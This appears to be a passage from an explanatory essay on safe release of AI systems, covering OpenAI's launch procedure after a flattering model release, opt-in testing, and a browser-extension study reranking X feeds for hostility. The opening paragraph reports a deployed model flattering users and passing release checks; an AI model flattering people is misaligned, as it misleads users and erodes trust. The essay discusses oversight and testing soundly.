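OpenAI's main failure under the release procedure was its pass mark, which set no limit on flattery and didn't count expert testers' doubts as a reason to stop the launch. The safe default did work, since OpenAI could restore the previous version.

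OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. This is the right policy, but its success depends on who decides when a release is already late. The company also said it would sometimes add an opt-in phase in which interested users try a model before release and report what they find.

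### Experiments with volunteers

An opt-in phase comes between a simulator and a silent A/B test. Researchers outside the social media companies have run something similar with a browser extension, in a study of partisan hostility on X published in *Science* in November 2025. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed, a language model scored the posts for hostility, and the extension reordered them before they appeared. The researchers didn't need X's permission or help.

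Because the participants knew they were in a study, the researchers could ask them how they felt. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by a little more than two points on a 100-point scale, and exposure to hostile posts also affected how angry and sad people were. Platforms could collect such answers in their own tests, but clicks are easier to collect because they are recorded automatically.

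The study used a fixed ranking rule, but the same set-up could test a learning agent, with volunteers agreeing in advance to limits on what it may show them. Developers could ask the volunteers about their sleep and mood every few days, compare the answers with the simulator's predictions, and return everyone to the ordinary feed if reported sleep or mood got worse.

The extension worked in desktop browsers, but most people scroll on their phones. It can only rearrange posts that the platform has already delivered, so it can't test an agent that picks from the whole catalogue. The participants' friends mostly stayed on the normal feed, so the experiment couldn't measure what happens when a whole network's feeds change. People who agree to let researchers alter their feed may also be calmer or more curious than those who refuse.

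A platform that invited its own users could remove the first two limits. If one user in 1,000 accepted, an app with 100 million users would have 100,000 volunteers. If none of them came to serious harm, the rule of three would rule out a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 33,000, at least among people who volunteer and during the test.
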